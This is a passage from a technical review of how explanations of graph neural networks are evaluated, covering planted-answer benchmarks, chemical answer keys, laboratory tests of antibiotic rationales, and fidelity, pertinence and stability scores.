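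They found a similar, unexpected imbalance in another dataset, where the class depended on whether one house was entirely blue or entirely green. The two tasks differ only in colour, but each pairing of network and explainer scored highly on just one of them. Some networks had apparently learned to detect blue houses and others green ones, treating the other colour as the default.

The most direct evidence comes from STARS, where the label depends on whether a graph has one star-shaped subgraph, two, or more than two. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks graphs that contained only the marked answers, which were disconnected stars. Every network put every graph in the class for three or four stars, even when there was just one. The stars alone were therefore not sufficient for these networks to tell the classes apart. This does not prove that the stars were unimportant in the original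 graphs, though. In the training data, the stars always had a random graph around them. The networks also added up the states of all the nodes to classify a graph, so removing most of the graph changed the total.

### Evidence that planted answers can still be useful

Planted answers can still be useful despite these failures. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) scored explainers both by agreement with the marked answer and by whether the explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two methods produced strongly correlated rankings on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules. If the networks had ignored the planted patterns altogether, how well an explainer found them should have had little to do with how well it described the network.

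Longa and colleagues also used BA-Shapes and saw no clear relation between plausibility and fidelity, except partly for the middle nodes of houses. Several explanations matched the house almost perfectly but had low fidelity. Differences in method could explain why the studies' results differ. Longa and colleagues mixed several architectures in one comparison, and for nodes they tested only whether the explanation was sufficient, which they say favours larger explanations. A strong correlation for one set of networks and explainers may therefore not hold for another.

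A test can also rank explainers correctly while giving them the wrong scores. In the roof example, it correctly places a faithful explainer, which scores 0.75, above one that chooses edges at random, which scores 0.5. The risk of misreading a score is greatest near the top, where methods compete. A rise from 0.75 to 0.95 could mean that an explainer has become better at identifying the edges the network used, or that it now includes the walls of the house, which the network never used.

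### Better answer keys

Explanations are hard to check because a trained network comes with no record of why it made its predictions. Funke and colleagues compare collecting the true explanation to asking a trained model what it was thinking. Researchers have tried to get around this by designing tasks in which a network is unlikely to be accurate unless it uses known parts of the input.

Faber and colleagues proposed three such tests, which their published code calls infection, community and saturation. In the infection test, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node along directed edges. The original version has five classes and uses four-layer networks. If only one infected node is within reach and only one shortest path leads from it, deleting any edge on that path changes the correct label. A network that still gives the right label for such altered graphs must depend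 on every edge of the path. It is therefore much harder for the network to bypass the marked edges than in tests where those edges form a house shape.

The saturation test covers evidence against a label and gradients that shrink to almost nothing. If a network uses a sigmoid to convert a score of 10 to a probability, the gradient of the probability with respect to the score is about 0.00005. A gradient explainer can then miss a feature whose complete removal would change the answer.

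Some nodes in Infection still have several possible correct explanations, or a large one. Longa and colleagues used a version with three classes and 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. When several short paths led from infected nodes to the target, they compared the explanation with each path and kept the best match. For a node with no infection within two steps, the correct explanation is everything within two steps, because the network has to check that all of it is healthy. With about four incoming edges per node, that is about 20 edges. Most of the networks were hard to explain for this class, probably because they treated it as the default.

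*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes the simpler remedy of treating the most compact pattern that determines the label as the correct answer, instead of the pattern the designers planted. For the house, this would be the triangular roof or the square walls. Explanations are then no longer penalized for leaving out superfluous edges, but the test does not establish which compact pattern a particular network uses. If the triangle and the square both determine the label, the answer key still has to accept either.

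The Zitnik Lab built ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs with marked explanations and lets researchers vary properties such as size and how similar neighbouring nodes are. Varying these properties helps reveal explainers that succeed on only one kind of graph. Longa and colleagues recommend reporting plausibility and fidelity together, since a large gap between them may mean the network has learned something other than the marked pattern.

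Researchers could also test the network before testing the explainers. They could show it graphs that contain only a roof, only walls or a complete house, embedded in the usual random base, and treat whatever controls the label as the correct answer. Or they could build the network by hand, as Vu and Thai did for the square. The answer is then known for certain, down to the message path, but hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones.

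### Chemical groups as the answer

Molecules seem to offer both real data and a known answer, since chemists can mark the groups that matter. In the mutagenicity data that Ying and colleagues used, the groups usually marked are NO₂ and NH₂. Luo and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.727 for GNNExplainer and 0.873 for PGExplainer against these groups.

An answer key that marks only NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the explanation for mutagenicity is incomplete. Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, cite an earlier finding that 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules also contain NO₂ or NH₂. A network that relied only on the presence of these groups would misclassify all of those molecules. An accurate network must therefore use additional information that the key leaves out, such as what the group is attached to. The groups can still be relevant, because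 a group can raise the risk of mutagenicity without making every molecule that contains it mutagenic.

Researchers can get a clearer known answer by labelling real molecules according to a rule. Behnam and Wang tested explainers on two such datasets. In one, the network has to detect a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. In the other, it has to detect both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen. The label depends on the marked group by definition, but a network may still recognise the group from only part of it or from something that usually accompanies it.

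The paper's results for benzene rings are below. CXGNN is the paper's own explainer, which fits a causal model around each node. The paper uses "accuracy" for the share of ring atoms found, which most researchers would call recall, and "recall" for the share of returned atoms that are correct, which most would call precision.

| Explainer | Ring atoms found | Returned atoms that are correct | Exact matches |
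|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 66.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
| PGM-Explainer | 33.3% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GEM | 72.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| OrphicX | 47.6% | 30.3% | 3.4% |
| CXGNN | 73.5% | 21.4% | 66.7% (looser rule) |

In Behnam and Wang's tests on real molecules, only one of the six earlier explainers matched any marked answers exactly. OrphicX, a method inspired by causal reasoning, matched 3.4% of the benzene answers and 5.5% of the fluoride–carbonyl ones. Behnam and Wang write that no existing explainer matched even one, which is inconsistent with their own figures. An exact match is a harsh standard, since one extra atom counts as a complete failure, but with rates this low, a chemist could not take the highlighted atoms as the exact group.

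In the table, CXGNN is scored by a looser rule than the earlier explainers, so their results are not directly comparable. CXGNN's exact-match rate on the molecules was only about 30%, so the paper introduced a rule that counts an explanation as correct if it lies inside the marked group and covers at least 60% of it. The scores of 66.7% for benzene and 75% for the other dataset use this rule.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If two thirds of CXGNN's explanations lay entirely inside the ring, on average at least two thirds of the atoms it returned would have been correct, but the reported share is 21.4%. The results for an artificial dataset in the same paper conflict in a similar way, with exact matches in 99.4% of graphs but only 61.7% of returned nodes correct. At least some of these figures must be wrong or based on a different definition from the one in the text.

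The older explainers' scores also raise doubts. The average molecule in the benzene dataset has about 20.5 atoms. If it contains one ring, atoms chosen at random would be correct about 29% of the time, compared with 18.9% for GNNExplainer. On the paper's house dataset, 37.6% of the nodes GNNExplainer chose were correct, while random choice would give about 42%. The original papers reported much higher scores. The low scores here may reflect poorly chosen settings or thresholds as much as a weakness of the method, so a more consistent experiment is needed to confirm the near-total absence of exact matches.

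*B-XAIC* (2025), a newer benchmark, also combines real molecules with labels whose reasons are known. It covers a range of tasks instead of a single chemical group, and it too reports limitations in existing explainers. Benchmarks like this remove much of the doubt about the chemical reason for a label. But as *BAGEL* points out about marked explanations in general, it is not always clear that the model used them.

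### Explanations in the laboratory

In drug discovery, researchers often want an explanation to suggest new compounds, which they can test directly. Testing them follows Bahi's advice to treat explanations in science as hypotheses. The most prominent example is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Wong, Zheng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

The researchers measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained groups of GNNs on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds. For promising candidates, they then searched for a rationale, a small connected part of the molecule that the network still scored as active when given that part alone. The search removed atoms and bonds step by step, using the network's predictions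 to decide which cuts to explore. Candidates that shared a rationale formed a possible new structural class.

The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the active ones were concentrated in the classes that the rationales had suggested. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin and thigh.

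Compounds with a particular structure killed bacteria, which is strong evidence about the chemistry whether or not anyone understands the network. The rationales were also practically useful because they organised an enormous list of predictions into a few groups that chemists could investigate.

Laboratory tests give weaker evidence about the model. Suppose that most active compounds in the training data contain both a certain ring and a chlorine atom, that the ring kills bacteria, and that the network bases its predictions on the chlorine. An explainer that wrongly reported that the network relied on the ring would lead chemists to effective drugs, while one that correctly reported the chlorine would lead them to compounds that fail. Whether the compounds work in the laboratory therefore does not establish whether the explanation is faithful to the network.

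Wong and colleagues' method has some protection against this, since every rationale had to pass a test on the network itself. The network's high score for the isolated part shows that the part is sufficient for a high prediction, but not that the network depended on it in the complete molecule, where other atoms might have been enough as well. The score may also be a poor guide to how the network handles complete molecules, because the network trained on those rather than on fragments. Finally, the rationale does not show which messages carried the information from the atoms to the prediction.

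Later work from the same laboratory shows that a network's predictions can lead to effective compounds without being explained. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan and colleagues used predictive networks to score chemical fragments and guide the generation of new molecules. Of the 24 designs they synthesised, seven showed selective activity against bacteria, and two of those reduced infections in mice. A successful compound is therefore evidence that the predictions were good, but only a comparison of results with and without an explanation can show whether the explanation helped.

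Researchers could take compounds with equally high predicted activity, some with the substructure highlighted by the explanation and some without, and test both sets in the laboratory. To learn about the model at the same time, they could make small changes to the substructure and compare the change in the network's prediction with the change in measured activity. If removing the substructure lowers the measured activity but barely affects the prediction, the explanation has identified real chemistry that the network does not depend on.

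## Scores used when no correct answer is known

Most real datasets have no planted pattern, and few explanations can be tested in a laboratory. In these cases, researchers test an explanation against the network itself. They remove either the part of the graph it highlights or everything else, and measure how much the prediction changes. The most common scores of this kind, called fidelity, need only the network's outputs, but they depend on how the researcher removes parts of the graph as well as on the quality of the explanation.

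### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

Let $E_i$ be the explanation for graph $G_i$, and let $P(y_i \mid G_i)$ be the probability that the network gives to the label $y_i$. The two scores are averages over $N$ graphs:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid G_i \setminus E_i)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(y_i \mid G_i) - P(y_i \mid E_i)\right]$$

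$\mathrm{Fid}^+$ measures how far the label's probability falls when the explanation is removed, so a high value means that the explanation was necessary. $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ measures how far it falls when only the explanation is kept, so a low value means that the explanation was sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $1-\mathrm{Fid}^-$, which is high only when $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ is high and $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is low.

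In the three-node line A–B–C, the network assigns a probability of 0.88 to A being positive. Removing the link B–C lowers the probability to 0.12, and removing A–B lowers it to almost 0.

| Explanation | $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| B–C | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Both links | 0.88 | 0 | 0.94 |

An explanation containing both links scores best, but it is the whole graph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation containing the entire input trivially gets the best scores, and that their improved version does not solve this problem. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of similar size.

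Papers do not name these scores consistently. *QGShap* (2025) uses the plus sign for keeping the explanation and the minus sign for removing it. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) calls fidelity-plus "sufficiency", while Azzolin and colleagues class it as a measure of necessity. Some papers also replace the probabilities with a count of how often the predicted label is right. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

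### Graphs unlike the training data

A network learns to be accurate on graphs like those it was trained on. A graph with a piece removed may be unlike any of them ("out of distribution"), so the network's output for it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. If the predicted probability of "mutagenic" falls after an NO₂ group is removed, the cause may be that the network relied on that group, or that the remaining fragment doesn't resemble a molecule.

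The problem is usually worse when only the explanation is kept. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the two-edge NO₂ group in MUTAG molecules. According to counts listed by Kosan and colleagues, whole molecules in the two standard mutagenicity datasets average about 20 and 31 edges. The isolated stars in the STARS experiment were a similar case.

As a result, plain fidelity can badly misrank explainers. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that plain fidelity sometimes rated completely random explainers above ones whose output matched the known answer.

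Explainers that use soft masks run into this problem while they are producing an explanation, before it is scored. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GCN on ordinary graphs containing a house or a ring, then tested it on the same graphs with weakened edges. It was accurate only when all the weights were close to 1. In one example, the network classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the pattern's edges had a weight of 0.9 and the other edges 0.3. That mask correctly gives the pattern's edges more weight than the others, but GNNExplainer's cross-entropy term would penalise it because the network misclassifies the masked graph.

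One remedy is to train a substitute network that can also handle weighted edges, and to explain the substitute instead. The two networks provably share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has a single correct explanation. The second condition is restrictive. It fails, for example, when a network can recognise a house by either its roof or its walls, because two accurate networks could then use different parts.

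Proszewska and Siddharth reviewed 19 earlier papers on explaining GNNs. By their count, 14 of the 16 that tested sufficiency did not account for out-of-distribution graphs. Papers from 2026 vary in how much they rely on the plain scores. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses them as its standard measure. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reports them only to compare methods under the same cuts. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on human annotations instead, because a poor fidelity score may only mean that the network generalises badly to altered graphs.

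### Robust fidelity

The repair that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 is to delete only a few edges at a time, chosen at random, so that the altered graphs stay close to real ones. Let $S_\alpha$ be a random selection that picks each edge with probability $\alpha$. The new scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1}^+ = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus S_{\alpha_1}(E))\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2}^- = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid E \cup S_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus E))\right]$$

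With the published settings, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the full graph and record the probability of the label.
2. For the first score, delete each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1, leave the rest of the graph alone, and run the network again.
3. For the second score, keep the whole explanation, delete each of the other edges with probability 0.1, and run the network again.
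4. Draw 50 samples for each score, and subtract the average probability from the one recorded in step 1.

For a molecule with 20 edges and a two-edge explanation, the network receives only those two edges under plain $\mathrm{Fid}^-$, but about 18 edges on average under the robust version. The robust scores give a weaker signal, however. For the first score, neither edge of the explanation is deleted in 81% of samples, so about 40 of the 50 runs repeat the original prediction. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0 and $\alpha_2$ to 1 would eliminate the out-of-distribution problem, but every explanation would score 0.

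Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on datasets where the correct explanations are marked. They damaged these explanations by known amounts, deleting some correct edges and adding some wrong ones, then measured the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits. A perfect $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ would have a correlation of −1, because it should fall as the damage grows, and a perfect $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ would have a correlation of 1.

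| Network | Dataset | Plain $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ | Plain $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
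| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores were almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked the explanations backwards, with the most damaged ones scoring best. Someone who didn't know the correct explanations would have had no warning of this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ranking was reversed because GIN generalises poorly on that task.

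The test also covers only missing edges. The researchers calculated each correlation with the proportion of added wrong edges held fixed, then averaged the results. The near-perfect correlations therefore show that the robust scores respond to missing edges, but not that they respond to superfluous ones. Azzolin and colleagues later proved that robust $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ does not respond to superfluous edges.

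### Changing the network instead

Another approach is GInX-Eval, one of the fixes that Di Mauro and colleagues list. It retrains the network on graphs with the explained parts removed, so that the network is not tested on a kind of input it was never trained on. If accuracy still drops, those parts contained information that the rest of the graph did not.

Retraining can leak information, because the shape of the removed part may itself reveal the class. If an explainer cuts rings out of toxic molecules and chains out of harmless ones, a new network can learn to recognise what is missing. Good accuracy after retraining also doesn't show that the original network ignored the removed edges. Kosan and colleagues found that networks retrained without the explained edges often predicted about as well as the originals, but this shows only that the rest of the graph also contained enough information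 to predict the label.

*F-Fidelity* avoids the leak by fine-tuning the network once, on inputs with random parts missing, before any explainer is involved. When Zheng and colleagues score an explanation, they never delete more of the input than was removed during fine-tuning. For example, if that limit is 10% of a 100-edge graph and the explanation has 40 edges, they delete at most a quarter of the explanation, or 10 edges. In their experiments, this method ranked deliberately degraded explainers more accurately than earlier scores did, but the data were images, time series and text, not graphs. The score also describes the fine-tuned network, which may rely on different evidence from the original.

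### Features and edges against a random order

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini and colleagues, July 2026) compares each explanation with random orderings of the edges, making the same cuts for both. If cutting edges disturbs the network regardless of which ones are cut, the disturbance appears with the random orderings too.

Their score, pertinence, starts from an explainer's ranking of edges or features. The researchers remove edges from the top of the ranking downwards until the prediction changes, with a limit of 100 removals. For features, they substitute values from a typical example of another class. They then do the same in a random order. If $K$ is the number of steps that the explainer's ranking needed, and $C(k)$ is the network's output after $k$ steps, the score against one random order is

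$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[C_{\text{explainer}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\right]$$

The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order has, averaged over many random orders. A score of 1 means the explainer's order had always lowered the output further, and a ranking with no useful information should score about 0.5.

The benchmark covered eight explainers and ten prediction tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets. It used two-layer GCNs and GATs and generated about two million explanations. The table compares GNNExplainer with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with that input.

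| Task | GNNExplainer, features | GNNExplainer, edges | Input×Gradient, features | Input×Gradient, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify nodes | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Predict a number for nodes | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Classify edges | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Predict a number for edges | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

In node classification, GNNExplainer ranked features nearly as well as Input×Gradient did, but ranked edges barely better than chance. One of the datasets, Cora, is a network of scientific papers whose features are words and whose edges are citations. Results like these suggest that a user could learn a lot from GNNExplainer's rankings about which words led a network to classify a paper as it did, but little about which citations mattered.

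An explainer may be better at identifying important features than important edges, or the reverse. In node classification, deconvolution, a gradient method that suppresses negative signals, scored 0.58 for features and 0.84 for edges. A single overall score would hide such differences, and a good feature score is no reason to trust an explainer's account of which edges mattered.

The gap on edges looks smaller when measured in deletions than in pertinence, which measures how often one order does better than the other but not by how much. In node classification, changing the prediction took an average of 42.8 edge removals in GNNExplainer's order and 38.4 in Input×Gradient's, with large variation between settings.

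Input×Gradient's high edge scores do not mean that it finds message paths, because it gives each link a single score for all layers.

Nerini and colleagues warn that ties distort the score. When the explainer's order and the random order lead to the same output, pertinence counts that step as a failure for the explainer. For example, node T has four messages of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Removing the largest changes the label at once, so no ranking can do better than one that starts with it. But a random order also starts with that message a quarter of the time, so the perfect ranking scores 0.75. For the same reason, one random order beats another at the first step with probability 3/8 rather than 1/2.

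A score below 0.5, such as GraphMask's 0.43 for edges in node classification, therefore doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than chance. Under the paper's guidelines, practitioners should nevertheless reject explanations that score below 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success, as the AUC does, would put the random baseline back at 0.5.

The benchmark also leaves out several explainers designed for graphs, including PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP. Nerini and colleagues included only methods that had an open-source licence, worked on every task, and scored both features and edges.

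### Scores that disagree

Azzolin and colleagues showed at a 2025 conference that faithfulness scores are not interchangeable. They described the existing scores using a common template, in which a researcher chooses which changes to make to the graph and how to measure their effect on the output. They then proved that, for some networks and graphs, allowing a different set of changes can move the same explanation's score across its entire range.

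One of their examples is a single-layer network applied to a line of nodes. Suppose the line has ten nodes and nine links. Only node 2 can send a message to node 1 in one layer, so only the link 1–2 affects node 1's prediction. A good explanation contains that link alone, and a bad one contains all nine. The table gives the chance that each test deletes the important link.

| Test of necessity | Good explanation, 1 link | Bad explanation, 9 links |
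|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole explanation ($\mathrm{Fid}^+$) | 1 | 1 |
| Delete each link with probability 0.3 (robust $\mathrm{Fid}^+$) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete exactly one link at random | 1 | 0.11 |

Only the third test can distinguish the explanations, because in the first two the eight useless links don't affect what happens to the useful one. Azzolin and colleagues recommend this third kind of test, with the number of deletions proportional to the average graph size in the dataset. Basing the number on the explanation's size would again make the test unable to distinguish the explanations, and basing it on the individual graph's size would let irrelevant parts of that graph affect the score.

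They then compared two scores on explanations from GSAT, a self-explaining network, with higher values meaning greater necessity:

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed number of deletions | 54 | 34 |

The explanation that was three times as large did slightly better on robust $\mathrm{Fid}^+$, and the small one did much better on the other score. A company could report whichever score was more flattering, so Azzolin and colleagues argue that a bank certifying its explanations should have to disclose how it calculated the score. They also found that the choice of changes could change the ranking of three self-explaining networks, but this evidence is weaker because some of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

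Smaller choices in how the score is calculated can also matter. For node T, keeping only P and Q raises the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.98, so $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is −0.10. Under the signed formula, this is better than the score of 0 for keeping everything. Azzolin and colleagues use the absolute value, which makes it an error of 0.10. The way edges are deleted also affects the score, since removing an edge and suppressing its messages can change the output by different amounts.

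A perfect faithfulness score is not always desirable. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that their layers never turn different inputs into the same state. For such a network, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is everything within $L$ steps of the node, where $L$ is the number of layers. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, so it explains nothing about the particular network. A useful explanation has to be more selective, which makes it less faithful.

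Researchers are still proposing better scores, such as the one in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), which is based on generalisation instead. But Vu and Thai's theorems limit any score calculated from outputs. An explanation that places the stored value at node 1 gets the same fidelity for the memory-at-1 and memory-at-3 models, although it is correct only for the first.

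### Repeating the explanation

Repeatability is easier to measure than faithfulness. If an explainer gives different explanations for the same network and graph, any one of them is incomplete at best.

Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on the same networks with three random seeds and took the top ten edges from each run. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They did the same for RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction and learns from many graphs instead of starting again on each one. The last column is a rough estimate of the overlap between two random choices of ten edges, calculated from the average size of the graphs.

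| Dataset | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.07 |
| MUTAG | 0.57–0.58 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18–0.19 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.05 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.45 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.18 means that two runs shared about three of their ten edges. GNNExplainer did better than chance throughout, but its highest figure is partly due to the small size of the AIDS molecules, which have about 16 edges on average.

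In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini and colleagues report a stability of 0.96 for GNNExplainer on edges in node classification, which seems to contradict this. However, the two studies used different tasks and measures. Nerini and colleagues compared the full lists of scores, and 0.96 on their scale corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.997. If many edges have nearly equal scores, tiny changes in those scores can replace half of the top ten edges while the full list barely changes. Users usually see only the top edges, so the overlap between top-ten lists is more relevant to them.

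Across Kosan and colleagues' runs, the explanations changed much more than their quality did. The researchers conclude that a prediction can have several equally good explanations. That would make sense where a graph contains more evidence than the network needs, such as two groups that are each enough for the label. Presenting one run's explanation as "the" reason would then be misleading. Running the explainer several times and reporting how often each edge appears would at least show the alternatives.

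Small changes to the graph are a harder test. When Kosan and colleagues added a few random edges, explainers that learn from many graphs were more stable than those that fit each graph separately, such as GNNExplainer. Explanations changed most on IMDB-B, the densest of the datasets, which gives explainers more edges to choose from. Agarwal and colleagues' bounds limit how much explanations can change for a few methods, but deliberate changes to the graph can do more damage than random ones. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that small alterations to a graph can drastically change the explanation while leaving the network's predictions correct.

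Differences between architectures are harder to interpret, because two networks may give the same label for different reasons. Kosan and colleagues compared explanations of GCNs with those of GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE networks and found low overlap. For GNNExplainer, though, much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. Its overlap on Proteins was 0.28 both between architectures and between seeds on one network, and on Mutagenicity it was about 0.43 between architectures and 0.47 between seeds. RCExplainer's overlap on Proteins, by contrast, fell from at least 0.85 between seeds to about 0.4 between architectures, which suggests that the networks did respond to different edges.

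Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer on a problem that every network solved perfectly. The networks had to distinguish two kinds of random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs link nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. Barabási–Albert graphs grow in the same way as the base of BA-Shapes, and this process produces a few large hubs. Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, how densely its neighbours were linked to one another, and its core number, which measures how deeply it sits in the well-connected part of the graph.

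Theory suggested that degree should matter most, but GNNExplainer often ranked neighbour degree or core number at least as high. The ranking changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the nodes' internal states and the random seed. Only the density of links among neighbours was consistently unimportant, as expected, since it is low in both kinds of graph. The rankings varied in the same way when the graph neural networks had to distinguish rewired versions of four real networks, which they again did with perfect accuracy.

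Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call the effect of the seed alarming, but it does not show that GNNExplainer is unreliable on a fixed GNN. Their seed changed the GNN's starting weights, so each run explained a different GNN. Those GNNs could legitimately have relied on different features, because the features overlap. For example, a GNN that receives every node's degree can compute the average degree of each node's neighbours in a single layer. Core number is also a better clue to the type of graph than the paper implies. If every new node in a Barabási–Albert graph joins with three links, as the paper's settings suggest, nearly all nodes have a core number of 3, whereas the values vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A GNN could separate the two kinds of graph by core number alone, and an explainer that reported this would be faithful, even though it contradicted the expected answer.

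A simple experiment would separate the two sources of variation by training several networks with different seeds, running the explainer several times on each, and comparing the variation within networks with the variation between them.

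## Explainers that follow messages layer by layer

An explainer can give the same answer on every run and still miss the route a message took. Deleting edges cannot distinguish the models in Vu and Thai's pairs, because it removes every copy of an edge at once. An explainer with access to the network's internals can block a single copy, in one layer or at one time step. Several methods also score individual copies or whole message paths, but they require more computation, and access alone does not guarantee the right answer.

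### Blocking one copy of an edge

The calculations in this part are not in Vu and Thai's paper, but they follow from the behaviour it states for each model. On the line 1–2–3, node 2 has the value 7 and node 3 has the value 4. Both models output 7 at node 1, but node 3 sends its value only in the two-source model. Suppose an explainer blocks the message from node 2 to node 1 in the first layer only. The 7 then never reaches node 1. In the two-source model, node 2 receives the 4 from node 3 in the first layer and passes it on in the second, so node 1 outputs 4. In the one-source model, node 2 receives nothing, so node 1 outputs 0.

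| Message blocked | Output, two-source model | Output, one-source model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 1, layer 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 to 1, layer 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 to 2, layer 1 | 7 | 7 |

The models respond differently to only one of the three blocks. An explainer that blocked only node 3's own message would still attribute no effect to node 3.

The same kind of test distinguishes the network that sends its features in layer 1 from the one that sends them in layer 2. Blocking a layer-1 message changes the first network's output but not the second's.

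For the memory models, Vu and Thai themselves suggest deleting an edge at only some time steps. Let node 3 read 8 in the first step and 3 in the second, and look at node 1's output in the second step:

| Link deleted | Memory-at-1 model | Memory-at-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| 1–2, first step only | 3 | 8 |
| 2–3, first step only | 3 | 3 |
| Either link, second step only | 8 | 0 |

If the link 1–2 is missing in the first step, node 1 does not receive the 8 in that step. The memory-at-1 model therefore has no stored value and outputs the new one, 3. In the memory-at-3 model, node 3 has stored the 8 and sends it in the second step. Deleting 2–3 in the first step instead would not distinguish the two models because, in the published construction, node 3 stores its value only after sending it to node 2 and getting it back.

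Blocking a message in one layer requires access to the network's internals, but deleting an edge at one time step may not. In the temporal GNNs that Vu and Thai analyse, every step uses the same table of edges. *GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) describes two common designs without this restriction: snapshot-based models, which take a separate graph for each time step, and event-based models, which take a stream of timestamped events. In both, an explainer can remove an edge or event at one moment simply by changing the input. *CoDy* (2024), an explainer for dynamic graphs, needs only the model's inputs and predictions. Theorem 3 as stated does not cover explainers that can make such changes, although they might still fail on some other pair of models.

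### Splitting a score into paths

Blocking copies one at a time takes many runs of the network. In a linear GNN, gradients give the same information in a single backward pass. He and colleagues show this by writing $g_u^{(0)}$, the rate at which node $v$'s score responds to node $u$'s features, as a sum over all message paths $\pi$ from $u$ to $v$:

$$g_u^{(0)} = \sum_{\pi} d^{(L)}_{j_{L-1}\to j_L}\cdots d^{(2)}_{j_1\to j_2}\; d^{(1)}_{j_0\to j_1}$$

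The path $\pi$ visits the nodes $j_0 = u, j_1, \ldots, j_L = v$. The factor $d^{(\ell)}_{i\to j}$ is the rate at which node $j$'s state after layer $\ell$ changes with node $i$'s state after layer $\ell-1$. The factors multiply along a path, and the products add up across paths.

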